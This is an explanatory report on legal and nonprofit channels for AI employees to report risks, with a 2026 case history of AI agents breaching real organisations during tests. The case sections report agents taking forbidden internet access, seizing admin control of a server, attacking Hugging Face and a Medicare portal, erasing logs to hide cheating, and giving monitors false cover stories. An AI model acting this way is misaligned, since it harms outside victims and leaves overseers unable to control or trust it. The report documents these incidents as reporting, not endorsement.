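- She has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, for instance because the damage could be irreversible.
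- She has reasonable grounds to believe that reporting to an authority would expose her to retaliation or would probably achieve nothing, for instance because someone may destroy the evidence.

The first of these is close to what the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter asked of AI companies. If the tester went to a newspaper first, she might have to persuade a judge that the danger was imminent or manifest, and experts could easily disagree about that.

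National law may also protect her less than the Directive requires. Koivula and Koch note in their guide to the Directive for AI employees that member states have different rules on going public, and often allow it only as a last resort. They also cite a 2024 Commission report that found several countries needed to improve their protection against retaliation. Their guide predates the AI Office's tool, and they expected reporting to a national authority to give the strongest protection. The Directive treats reports to the AI Office and to a national authority alike, but the tester would be wise to check that Irish law does too.

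### Breaches and dangers

The Directive protects people who report breaches of EU law, so reporting a danger is not enough by itself. But it defines a breach broadly, including conduct that obeys the letter of a rule but defeats its purpose, and breaches that are very likely to happen. An engineer who expects agents to escape from next week's test could therefore report in time to stop it, if she reasonably suspected that the company was neglecting a legal duty.

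For the largest models, a serious danger will often involve a suspected breach, because the AI Act obliges developers to address such dangers. Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) lists the risks they must address, including biological incidents, cyber offences, harmful manipulation and AI acting outside human control. If a company released the model she tested with weak safeguards, the tester could reasonably suspect that it had failed in this duty. Her case would be weaker if the company had recorded her results, added safeguards and judged the remaining risk acceptable, because she might then be disagreeing with its judgement rather than reporting a breach.

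Koivula and Koch also consider it unclear whether the Directive covers risks that arise only from a company's internal use of a model. This uncertainty matters because a developer may use a powerful model for its own research long before releasing it.

The tool accepts a wider range of reports than the Directive protects. AIWI quotes the Commission as inviting information on "any other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust". An employee who suspects that a chatbot is making some users ill can therefore send her evidence without naming a rule the company has broken. The Office would keep her name confidential. But if her employer identified her anyway, she could be sure of protection from dismissal only if she had reasonably believed she was reporting a breach.

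### Serious incidents and the Code of Practice

Article 55 of the AI Act also requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the threshold in SB 53.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, offers companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the Act. It sets deadlines for a company's first report, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved:

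| What the model led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the copying of model weights out of the company | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of laws that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

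The deadlines apply even if the company only considers it reasonably likely that its model caused the incident. It must then update the Office at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and send a final report within 60 days after that.

The Code's threshold for harm is lower than SB 53's. The attack on Hugging Face, which may fall outside SB 53, looks like a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code, which would have to be reported within five days. Commission officials told Reuters that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed them of their incidents before the public learned of them. The officials did not say how long before, so it is unclear whether the companies met the deadline. It is also unclear how much the companies left out.

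The Code also addresses reports by staff. Its examples of a healthy risk culture include telling workers every year about the company's whistleblower policy and not retaliating against a worker who gives the authorities information about systemic risks that she reasonably believes to be true. The second example goes further than the Directive because it covers risks even when no one has broken a law. However, these are only examples of good practice, and a dismissed employee cannot sue her employer for breaking the Code. A company can also decline to sign it, as Meta did in 2025.

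### A report from San Francisco

Suppose the tester has the same job in San Francisco, under a Californian contract, and her company sells the model in Europe. She reports a suspected breach of the AI Act to the Office. AIWI confirms that an employee in California can use the tool. The Office can keep her identity confidential and investigate her employer, because the AI Act applies to models on the European market wherever the developer is based.

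EU law cannot protect the job of the tester in San Francisco. According to Koivula and Koch, the Directive's protection depends on whether EU law governs the working relationship, so a colleague with an Irish contract could send the same report and be protected. If the company identified the tester and dismissed her, an American court would almost certainly apply American law. SB 53 does not list the AI Office as a recipient, and California's general whistleblower statute covers violations of federal, state and local law, not European law. The federal trade secret immunity does not mention foreign officials either. She could therefore lose her job and be sued for sending the AI Office results that she could safely have reported to California's Attorney General.

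AIWI suggests that she may qualify for protection through the SEC if her company misled its shareholders, but Dodd-Frank would protect her only if she reported to the SEC as well as to Brussels.

She could reduce the risk by telling the Office which test to ask about and leaving out the results. That might still breach her NDA, but it would reveal much less confidential information. The Office could then demand the results from the company or repeat the test itself.

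## Independent intermediaries for AI employees

The tester in San Francisco may want to ask someone whether her results are as alarming as she thinks before she sends anything to Brussels or California's Attorney General. Her employer will learn that somebody is worried if she asks through the company's hotline, and asking a regulator is already a disclosure.

An intermediary can advise an employee before she discloses anything, hold her report until colleagues submit similar ones, and pass it to a regulator or journalist without her name. Two small non-profits, AIWI and Psst, offer most of these services to AI employees. AIWI also evaluates companies' whistleblowing policies, and Psst runs an encrypted "safe" for reports.

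### Advice without secrets

AIWI's advice service, Third Opinion, takes questions that contain no confidential information and do not reveal the asker's employer. The tester might ask how much help with a biological weapon a model would have to give before a responsible developer held it back. AIWI's *Third Opinion* page describes what would happen next:

1. She submits the question through Tor, a network that hides where a message comes from, and receives a login code. AIWI stores no email address, so she has to keep checking for replies.
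2. AIWI helps her refine the question, usually in an anonymous call, and they choose independent experts together.
3. The experts accept confidentiality terms before they see the question. AIWI relays their answers and her follow-up questions, which can take several weeks.
4. AIWI deletes the conversation after 21 days of inactivity.

The service is free, and AIWI promises not to act on an employee's question without her consent. If the answers worry her, AIWI refers her to organisations with lawyers. It can then introduce those lawyers to the experts who answered her question, according to AIWI's *Supporting frontier AI employees to raise concerns*.

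Because she is not allowed to share confidential information, the experts can describe the results that would justify delaying a release, but they cannot judge whether her own test was sound. She has to compare her results with their description herself. The answers could still help someone who mainly fears that she is overreacting. *Launching Third Opinion* (2024), the post that introduced the service, argues that developers benefit too, because employees may otherwise leak a concern just to find out whether it is serious. AIWI gives no usage figures in its descriptions of the service, so it is unclear how often the service has helped employees or developers.

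### Information escrow and Callisto

An employee who is sure of what she saw may still not want to be the first to report it, because the first accuser faces disbelief and retaliation without the support that later accusers have. If each witness waits for another to go first, nobody reports, even though they might all have been willing to report together.

Ayres and Unkovic's 2012 law review article *Information Escrows* proposes a way round this first-mover disadvantage. People give sensitive information to an escrow agent, a trusted intermediary who forwards it only under conditions set in advance. A victim of sexual harassment, for example, could instruct the agent to send her complaint to the authorities only if at least one other person accuses the same individual.

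Callisto, an online system for reporting sexual assault at American colleges, put this idea into practice. Marginal Revolution's *Conditional assurance contracts for reporting sexual assault* (2014) described how Callisto, then still in development, drew on the article. Callisto opened at Pomona College and the University of San Francisco in 2015, and about a dozen campuses were using it by 2018. A student could save a dated record, send it to the college, or have Callisto hold it until another student named the same attacker.

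Callisto said that victims who visited its site were about five times as likely to report to their college as those who did not. This figure probably overstates the site's effect, because students who look up a reporting site are more likely to be considering a report already. The comparison also covers everything the site offered, so it does not show how much the matching contributed.

### Psst's safe

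Psst modelled its safe loosely on a later version of Callisto. It opened the safe to tech and government insiders in January 2025, on the day of President Trump's inauguration, as TIME reported. After describing her concern, the tester would have three options, according to Psst:

- She can ask to speak to a lawyer immediately.
- She can keep the report sealed until it matches another, and speak to a lawyer then.
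- She can store it privately with a date stamp, in case she wants to act later.

A worker's browser encrypts her report before sending it to Psst. In the first version of Psst's safe, the company's name and her area of work stay readable so that Psst can look for matches. Only Psst's lawyers have the key to the rest. They promise to open a report only if it matches another and its author has asked for advice if there is a match. They then contact each person separately, without revealing the other's identity. The two can act together if both agree.

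The tester would have to trust this promise, because the lawyers could technically read her report at any time. A Harvard research group has built a prototype that would reduce the need for such trust. The prototype splits each encrypted report into fragments and stores them on servers run by different organisations, according to Trapp's *Selfhood in the Shadows*. The servers release the fragments only when enough reports concern the same company and subject, so Psst would have nothing to decrypt before then. In June 2026, Psst's *About Us* page was still advertising for an engineer to build the next version of the safe from the group's prototypes.

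Psst offers a free first legal consultation, which it tries to arrange within five days. It accepts concerns about conduct that may be legal, which suits the tester, but it does not accept bulk deposits of documents, according to AIWI's *Psst* profile. If she decides to go further, Psst can help her file a report with a regulator or find a journalist without revealing her name.

Psst received about 100 requests for support in its first year, including deposits from 55 people in a test version of the safe, co-founder Jennifer Gibson told the Global Investigative Journalism Network for its *New Tools to Reduce the Risks for Whistleblowers*. She said the system had found at least one match, but most people wanted to speak to a lawyer right away. The safe has therefore worked more as a route to a lawyer than as an escrow. Psst's best-known clients include WhatsApp's former head of security and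 a former Microsoft employee who exposed the company's AI contracts with oil producers, but neither case was about the dangers of a frontier model.

The Signals Network, an older and larger intermediary, also sees few cases from the industry. Its *2025* review reports that it received 556 requests for support that year and directly helped 79 whistleblowers. According to its *Whistleblowers & AI*, technology and AI made up 11% of its cases, which would be about nine of those 79 people.

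### Three employees with parts of one pattern

Psst encourages people to report even if they know only part of the story. In a hypothetical example, three employees of one developer each know something about a chatbot that is making some users ill.

| Employee | What she knows | Month of deposit |
|---|---|---|
| Support worker | Complaints that the chatbot encouraged a relative's delusions have tripled | March |
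| Data analyst | The latest version contradicts users much less often in long conversations | May |
| Product manager | Executives rejected a fix because it would have reduced usage | August |

Each fact alone could have an innocent explanation. For instance, the chatbot may have three times as many users, or the fix may have caused other problems. But together, the reports suggest a harm, its cause and a decision to tolerate the harm.

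If the safe opens after two matching reports, a lawyer sees the first two in May. If it needs three, she waits until August but also learns what the executives knew. A higher threshold means each employee's report is joined by more reports from colleagues, but it also leaves the chatbot unchanged for longer. The tester with the biological weapon result should probably not wait for a match, because her evidence is serious on its own.

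The reports also have to match, which is harder here than in Callisto, where two students name the same person. The three employees would name the same company but work in different areas, so Psst's first version might not connect their reports. The Harvard prototype uses subject labels instead, such as "fraud" or "AI safety", but the support worker might choose a different label from the analyst. If the labels are very broad, a report about biological weapons and another about escaping agents could both be labelled "AI safety" and be opened by mistake. A sealed safe protects the people who use it, but it also prevents anyone from searching all the reports for patterns, the way the FDA's analysts do.

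An escrow also needs a lot of users. Suppose each of the three employees has a 10% chance of making a deposit, independently of the others. If the support worker makes one, the chance that at least one of the others will too is 1 − 0.9² = 19%, and the chance that both will is 0.1² = 1%. If each had a 50% chance, these figures would be 75% and 25%. An escrow should encourage deposits by making them less risky, but only among people who have heard of it. Gibson said Psst needed to make its matching feature better known.

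### Confidentiality agreements and legal privilege

A non-profit is an outsider under an NDA, however good its intentions, so an employee who types a test result into its website could breach the agreement even if nobody there reads it.

AIWI deals with this by keeping secrets out of Third Opinion, and it tells its experts never to advise anyone to break a contract. Psst relies on attorney-client privilege, which generally prevents the disclosure in court of confidential communications between a client and her lawyer about legal advice. By asking Psst to contact her, immediately or after a match, the tester confirms that she is seeking legal advice, which Psst says makes her information privileged.

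That is a good reason to involve a lawyer early, but privilege covers what she tells her lawyer, not the underlying facts. In a lawsuit, the company could still question her about the test or demand her own copies of the results. American courts also do not usually treat a client's identity as privileged. She would be safer using Psst's option to stay anonymous even to its lawyers, with a contact address that does not identify her.

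Privilege does not change the terms of the tester's NDA either. The federal trade secret immunity could cover what she tells a lawyer, but only if she suspects a violation of law. She could first describe her situation without the results and ask the lawyer whether the release might break a law. If the lawyer gives her reason to suspect it does, she has a much stronger basis for handing over the results.

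Storing a report privately is riskier, because Psst's argument for privilege depends on the person having asked for legal advice, and someone who uses this option has not. Conversations with AIWI are not privileged either, and AIWI warns of this in its *Contact Hub* for people who want it to recommend a support organisation. A court could also order AIWI to hand over Third Opinion conversations that it has not yet deleted.

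### Monitoring, money and missing powers

Encryption does not help much if the employer can see the screen. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, Psst asks people before they make a deposit whether they are using a work device or network, and warns that even a personal phone can be unsafe if it has a workplace app. AIWI recommends that employees use a public network and have a language model on their own computer rewrite their question, so that their writing style does not identify them. Even if these precautions hide the report, the company still has its record of who opened the test results. Psst accepts fragments, which helps a little because employees can describe what they remember without going back to the files.

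Both organisations also need funding. According to *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve AI oversight* (Jones, 2025), Psst had five employees and was funded by a private tech foundation and individual donors. A foundation with shares in AI companies could lose money because of a disclosure, so insiders have reason to ask who the donors are. But donations let Psst help people whose cases will never bring in money. A lawyer who works for a share of an award has little reason to represent the tester if her warning leads to no penalty.

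A whistleblower who suffers retaliation may need far more than a free consultation. AIWI's *AI Whistleblower Defense Grants* page puts the usual legal fees in such cases at $20,000 to $200,000 and lists three funds that can contribute. LASST specialises in AI safety and pays only legal costs, while Psst and The Signals Network may also pay for living expenses or counselling. All three decide case by case, so an employee considering a report cannot count on their help.

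The two non-profits are also closely connected. AIWI refers people to Psst, and Gibson, now Psst's executive director, contributed to AIWI's evaluation of OpenAI's policy, so their recommendations of each other are not independent evidence of quality. Annual figures on matches, referrals and outcomes would be more useful for judging it.

Neither organisation can make a developer produce a document, which is the most serious limitation. If the company denies what three employees have said, Psst has only their accounts. Its defenders can reply that several consistent accounts are harder to dismiss as a grudge than a single one, and that Psst can take the accounts to an authority that can demand records.

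Ed Pierson, the former Boeing manager who warned about exhausted factory workers, now sits on Psst's board. He argues that the public might have learned more about Boeing's problems sooner if he could have connected with other employees. That is plausible, since he knew about the factory and others knew about MCAS, but Psst could not have made Boeing hand over the simulator results.

### Interviews by an outside verifier

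An employee can also share what she knows without starting a report, if an outsider asks her. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers how governments could check that others were following shared rules on AI. Alongside technical methods such as monitoring AI chips, it suggests that a verifier could interview the people who do the work and look for inconsistencies in their answers.

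They describe interviews as relatively simple and note that there are precedents. They consider the effectiveness unclear because it depends on how well people helping to hide a violation can lie. Better lie detection might help, but they warn that it could be abused.

The proposal concerns agreements between states, but interviews could solve some of the same problems inside a single company. If a verifier spoke privately to everyone on the testing team, the tester would not have to come forward, and the interview itself would not identify her as the complainant. The verifier could also question the support worker, the analyst and the product manager without waiting for all three to use the safe or choose the same label.

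This would work only if the company could not sit in on the interviews or use NDAs to limit the answers. A verifier that the company had invited voluntarily might hesitate to ask hard questions for fear of losing access. A law could guarantee access and let the verifier check the answers against the company's records. The verifier would still need to know what to ask, and an intermediary could help. For example, the tester could have Psst's lawyers suggest a question about her results, which the verifier would then ask the whole team.

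## How AI incidents came to light in 2026

When interviewed, employees can tell a verifier only what they have noticed. In 2026, AI agents from four developers broke into other organisations' systems, and often nobody at the developer noticed for weeks or months. Hugging Face, the victim of one attack, disclosed it first, and Anthropic announced its own cases. Australia's prime minister revealed a breach of a government website. The Information and the Wall Street Journal broke the news about Meta and Google.

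| Incident | Date of event | Developer knew | Victim or authority told | Made public | First public source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19 July (alert), 20 July (link to the attack) | 20 July | 16 July by the victim, 21 July by OpenAI | Hugging Face |
| OpenAI agent enters a Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 23 September | Australia's prime minister |
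| Anthropic's models breach three organisations | From April | 24 July | 27 July | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Google's Gemini breaches three companies | May | Late July | Date not public | By 18 September | The Wall Street Journal |
| Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 breaches one company | Not public | Probably late July | Date not public | 5 August | The Information |

Nobody has publicly credited a report through a confidential channel with exposing any of the five incidents. Such reports normally stay secret, so someone may have made one.

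### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face detected the intrusion through its own monitoring. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that an autonomous AI system carried out the attack, that the company had told law enforcement, and that the company did not know which model was used. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

On 19 July an alert led OpenAI to its own agents, and a day later its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in, so the companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged on 21 July, ten days after the attack began, that its models were responsible. It correctly credited its security team with discovering the activity internally, though the alert came three days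 after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the break-in.

Some OpenAI staff had seen warning signs much earlier, as OpenAI explained in a technical report that August:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, where agents left each other notes, and saw cases of forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, staff responding to a security alert traced it to agents in a hacking test, who were using the message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop.
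- On 5 July, after an outage, staff found that someone had taken administrator control of Artifactory, the program that hosted the board. OpenAI took it offline, fixed the weaknesses it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July.

The attack on Hugging Face began four days after testing resumed and 46 days after the first of these observations. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. It says the leaders in charge of detecting incidents did not know at the time about the message board or how much the agents' communication mattered. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* that OpenAI researchers said in early August that the agents had used the board without the company's knowledge. The technical report shows that some employees did know, but the information did not reach the people who needed it,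 much like the warning before the crash of Flight 514.

A reporting channel for near misses could have brought these observations together, but it would have had to be quick. This attack came within seven weeks of the first sign, and SB 53 requires summaries for directors only once a quarter. Anonymity would also have been hard to preserve because, according to CyberScoop, only a small number of OpenAI staff used the internal model that did most of the damage.

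Outsiders have looked less closely at what the staff knew. OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the agents' behaviour, but only for 7 to 13 July (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). The request did not cover the decisions made in May and June.

### The Medicare portal

The Australian case is unusually well documented because the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in November after Senator Fatima Payman requested them. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives the sequence of events in Australian time. Early on 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It took both public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded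 the incident by 12 August, after a review of past runs.

OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September, at least 29 days later. OpenAI emailed an address meant for security tips from the public, and nobody at the agency noticed the message for almost 36 hours. The agency confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard only on 19 September.

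Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the breach on 23 September. He said that there was no evidence that the agent had reached anyone's personal Medicare information, but that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to tell the government, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*.

The government had not been eager to publish either. On 18 September the agency's head of information security wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree to keep the breach private unless both sides consented to disclosure. An authority that receives a notice may have its own reasons for silence, such as embarrassment or an unfinished repair. In this case, a senator's request for records let the public see how both sides had handled the notice.

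On 16 September, OpenAI introduced rules for publishing incidents and disclosed six earlier cases, according to Yeni Şafak's *Google confirms AI model breached three real companies in May test*. It promised to publish within six business days when an incident is "ready for disclosure" and within 12 when it needs a minor investigation. If the 12-day limit had applied to the Medicare breach, counting from 12 August, the public would have learned of it by 28 August. But the promise is voluntary, and OpenAI decides when an incident is ready.

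### Three developers and one testing company

Anthropic, Google and Meta hired Irregular, an Israeli company that tests how well models can hack. In a typical exercise, the model had to break into a fictional organisation's computers and find a hidden piece of text. The test systems should have been isolated from the internet, but a configuration error left them connected.

Anthropic searched for such incidents because of OpenAI's announcement. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its Claude models had broken into real systems, belonging to three organisations. In the most serious case, a fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. The model took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of the company's data, and continued after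 recognising that the system was real.

Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had known about the open connection, and the two victims Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic told the public six days after identifying all three incidents. Only OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face was faster among the year's voluntary disclosures, and in that case, unlike Anthropic's, a victim was already investigating the break-in.

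Irregular said in a statement quoted in TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing* that it notified all the developers concerned in late July. Google then said nothing publicly for about seven weeks. According to Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test*, Google said it had informed the three companies and federal authorities, but it confirmed the breaches publicly only after questions from the Wall Street Journal.

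Google argued that Gemini had caused no damage and had stopped once it identified the systems as real. It compared the episode to a bug bounty, in which a company invites outsiders to find its security flaws and pays them for it. The comparison is weak because the three companies had not invited such testing. Yeni Şafak reported that Jack Cable, who runs the security company Corridor, objected that models were exceeding their bounds and "doing actual cyberattacks". The lack of damage is a better reason for issuing a short notice than for issuing none, since other companies using Irregular's tests could have learned from a notice.

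Meta's case is the only one of the five that anonymous sources are known to have exposed. "People familiar with the matter" told The Information that Muse Spark 1.1 had hacked another company, and one said the model had changed the company's internal systems. The sources may have worked for Meta, Irregular or someone else. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) dates Meta's confirmation to 5 August, while Osmonbekov dates the original story to 6 August. Meta promised a full retrospective once it had the facts. The leak came within about two weeks of Irregular's notice, so Meta may have been planning to publish anyway.

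A government evaluator can also publish what it finds. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of its tests, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges. Irregular knew about incidents at three developers, but they were its clients and it left the public announcements to them. SB 53 protects developers' own staff, so it would not cover an Irregular employee who wanted to report those clients.

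### Whether the law required a notice

It is unclear whether any of the developers had a legal duty to notify an authority. None of the five incidents is known to have caused enough harm to require a report under SB 53, and the only other basis for a duty under that law is its category for models that deceive their developer.

The Hugging Face attack comes closest to meeting the law's requirements. OpenAI found that models had sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to hide their cheating from the evaluator. That is some evidence of deception, though the law also requires a materially greater risk of catastrophe. There is no public evidence of similar deception in the other four cases. Google says Gemini stopped by itself, and Anthropic says its models mostly believed they were still inside the exercise.

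European rules on serious cybersecurity breaches fit these incidents better. Commission officials say OpenAI and Anthropic informed the Commission before going public, but it is not publicly known whether Google or Meta did, or whether the rules covered all the tested models. In Australia, Information Age reported that the responsible minister had been given a briefing saying the Medicare breach had no regulatory implications. The government now plans dedicated AI safety legislation for 2027.

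### What employees said in public

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned publicly on 8 September and wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were "gambling with our lives". In a New York Times article republished by The Irish Times, he said that incidents such as the Hugging Face attack had increased his fear that models were developing faster than companies could control them. A colleague wrote in a group chat that Coxon had only said publicly what they had all been saying.

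Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher who stayed at Anthropic, later put the chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Current and former staff formed a Coalition of Concerned AI Staff to help employees hold companies to their safety commitments. Employees also spoke out in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", and in recorded testimonies shared with Reuters.

Most of this was judgement about risk rather than evidence of an incident. An investigator can read the logs to check whether an agent entered a server on 19 June, but cannot use any document to confirm that the chance of extinction is above 10%, although they can ask Hubinger for his reasons. A worry shared by many people with inside knowledge is a good reason to look for evidence, but an authority cannot determine from it which company to inspect or which records to demand.

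Confidentiality agreements probably help explain why employees offered many opinions but little evidence. A researcher can say she is frightened without revealing a trade secret, but publishing a test transcript is riskier. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) notes that Anthropic reported a fourth hacking incident after a researcher resigned over safety. The order of events alone does not show that the resignation prompted the disclosure.

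In response to the public statements, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development. The Irish Times also reported that companies feared an agreement to pause could breach antitrust law, and that both developers were preparing to sell shares to the public. Coxon and his colleagues had added to the pressure for a slowdown, which a confidential report to a regulator could not have done.

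On 24 November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at the two companies. The sources said many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely. They also said the most advanced models had hidden their reasoning or given false "cover stories" to satisfy the people monitoring them. The first claim is a judgement, but the second is a factual claim that someone with the models' names and the test transcripts could check.

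OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even if that put it at a disadvantage. It also said it had delayed training a recent model so that it could improve security. In the replies Mills quotes, the companies discussed their caution but not the alleged cover stories. The sources could give an authority the details it needs to test the allegation about cover stories, without having to persuade it that the models are too dangerous to release.

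### What a staff channel could have changed

An employee can report an incident only after someone has noticed it, so it helps to split each delay into the time before the developer found out and the time after.

| Incident | From event to developer's knowledge | From knowledge to publication | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 8 days | 2 days | 10 days |
| Medicare portal | Up to 54 days | At least 42 days | 96 days |
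| Anthropic's earliest case | 85 to 114 days | 6 days | 91 to 120 days |
| Gemini | 7 to 13 weeks | 7 to 8 weeks | 16 to 20 weeks |
| Meta | Unknown | Probably 1 to 2 weeks | Unknown |

The ranges reflect events and notices for which only a month, or part of one, is public. The Hugging Face row understates what a channel could have done, because it starts with the attack rather than the warnings in May. An employee's report might have done more good in this case than in any other. If the people who saw the message board had reached a leader willing to stop the tests, the attack might not have happened.

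In the Medicare case, someone on OpenAI's security team could have alerted Australia up to 29 days sooner, and perhaps more if the team found the breach well before 12 August. That person would have faced much the same legal risk as the tester in San Francisco who writes to Brussels. A confidential report about Gemini might have told the public little new, because Google says it had already told the authorities and the victims. It could still have helped an authority check Google's claim that there was no damage.

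No staff channel could have exposed Anthropic's incidents in the spring, because nobody had read the relevant logs. Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, told Osmonbekov she was surprised that developers had not been monitoring their models in real time. Victims did not reliably detect the intrusions either. Hugging Face caught its intruder, but Services Australia and the two companies Anthropic reached did not catch theirs.

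Disclosure by one company helped uncover incidents at others. Hugging Face's announcement helped OpenAI recognise that its own agents had carried out the attack, and OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic's search. Anthropic contacted Irregular on 27 July, around the time Irregular notified the other developers. If OpenAI had handled the attack privately, as Google handled its breaches, Anthropic might not have searched its 141,006 runs that month.

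## One employee's report followed through each channel

As far as is publicly known, no employee's report exposed any of the AI incidents of 2026, so evidence about how whistleblowers fare has to come mostly from other industries. Beri and Baker picked 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one on Wikipedia and one from the Government Accountability Project, an American group that works with whistleblowers. They spent 90 minutes to three hours on each case, relying mainly on interviews and press reports. Where the sources didn't settle a question, they gave a range, counting every unclear case as a no for the lower figure and as a yes for the higher one.

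| What happened | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Worked for the organisation they reported | At least 90% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Doubted that anyone would act | 40–83% |
| Made their first report to an outsider | 50% |
| Made their last report to an outsider | At least 83% |

The sample is biased towards famous cases in which the whistleblower got through to someone. It leaves out people who stayed silent. It also leaves out people who rang a hotline, got a good answer and went back to work, so it probably makes internal channels look worse than they are. Anonymity is probably more common than the sample's 13%, because anonymous cases make poorer news stories. The move towards outsiders is better supported, because Beri and Baker found the same pattern in earlier research that did not select for fame.

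### A missing test result

In this hypothetical case, the AI tester from the opening example works in California for a large, privately owned developer. Her test shows that a new model, once jailbroken, gives expert help with a biological weapon. The company releases the model and publishes a summary of its risk tests that omits her result. Eight people, including her, know about the result, and nobody has been hurt. Her manager may have hidden the result, or may have dropped it because another team added a filter and a later test found no problem. She doesn't know which, so she can't be certain that the company has broken the law.

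The omission still helps her legally. Previously she could point only to a danger, but now she can suspect a violation, because SB 53 bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. The law also lets developers redact details to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but they must describe what they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. If the summary mentions no redaction, she has good reason to ask why it leaves out her result.

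Inside the company, she can, without breaching her NDA, show the result to colleagues cleared to see it. The company can check her claim by opening the test log. SB 53 protects her if she has reasonable cause for her suspicion and tells a manager with authority over her or a colleague in a risk role who can investigate. If there is an innocent explanation, reporting internally is the quickest way to hear it. But the people who answer her may be the ones who approved the summary.

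California's Attorney General is a safer recipient. SB 53 protects her report to him on the same terms, her NDA can't bar it, and she can use the state's whistleblower hotline. The federal trade secret immunity should cover the result too, now that she suspects a violation. He can subpoena the company's records, but SB 53 doesn't provide for his office to test the model. He would rely on the company's documents or hire an expert, so she should give him the test's name and date.

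To go to the SEC, she needs to suspect that the company misled investors, for instance by showing them the summary while raising money. Dodd-Frank would protect her once she had reported to the SEC in writing, and SEC rules stop the company from using her NDA against her. The trade secret immunity would also cover disclosing the result to the SEC. The SEC can compel documents and testimony, though it would probably need outside help to judge how dangerous the result was. SB 53's remedies add to those under other state laws, and she can report to both authorities.

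The EU's AI Office is best placed to verify her claim because it can test the model. It is also the riskiest of the three authorities for her, since she has a Californian contract and could lose her job or face a trade secret claim. If she writes to it at all, she should probably send only the name of the test.

Lawyers at an intermediary such as Psst can tell her which of these reports the law covers before she hands over the result, but the intermediary cannot protect her job or verify anything. She could also leave a sealed report in Psst's safe. If each of her seven colleagues independently had a 10% chance of doing the same, the chance of at least one match would be 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%.

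### How far anonymity protects her

Suppose the company learns of a report and knows only that its author is one of the people who had seen the result. If there are eight of them, a random guess has a 1 in 8 chance of being right. Document logs could improve the guess if they show, for example, that only a quarter of the group had opened the file the report describes. Writing style could also help if the report fits the tester's style five times as well as it fits each remaining colleague's. If n people remain, including the tester, the chance that she wrote it is then 5/(5 + n − 1).

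| People who know | Random guess | After the logs | After the logs and writing style |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12.5% | 50% | 83% |
| 80 | 1.25% | 5% | 21% |
| 800 | 0.125% | 0.5% | 2.5% |

The quarter and the factor of five are invented, but companies can use both methods. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* describes how OpenAI's security team reportedly feeds news articles into a model that can search internal documents, Slack messages and email. The model then suggests which files contain the leaked information and who had access to them. The claim comes from one unnamed source, and it is unclear whether the method has caught anyone.

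Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, tested whether a language model could identify authors by their writing style. They gave it up to 500 earlier news articles by each suspected author and scored it from 0 to 1, combining the share of its attributions that were right with the share of the author's articles it found. The model scored 0.83 with one suspect, 0.60 with three and 0.36 with ten. A short report may be harder to attribute than a news article, but an employer may have years of each suspect's messages to compare it with.

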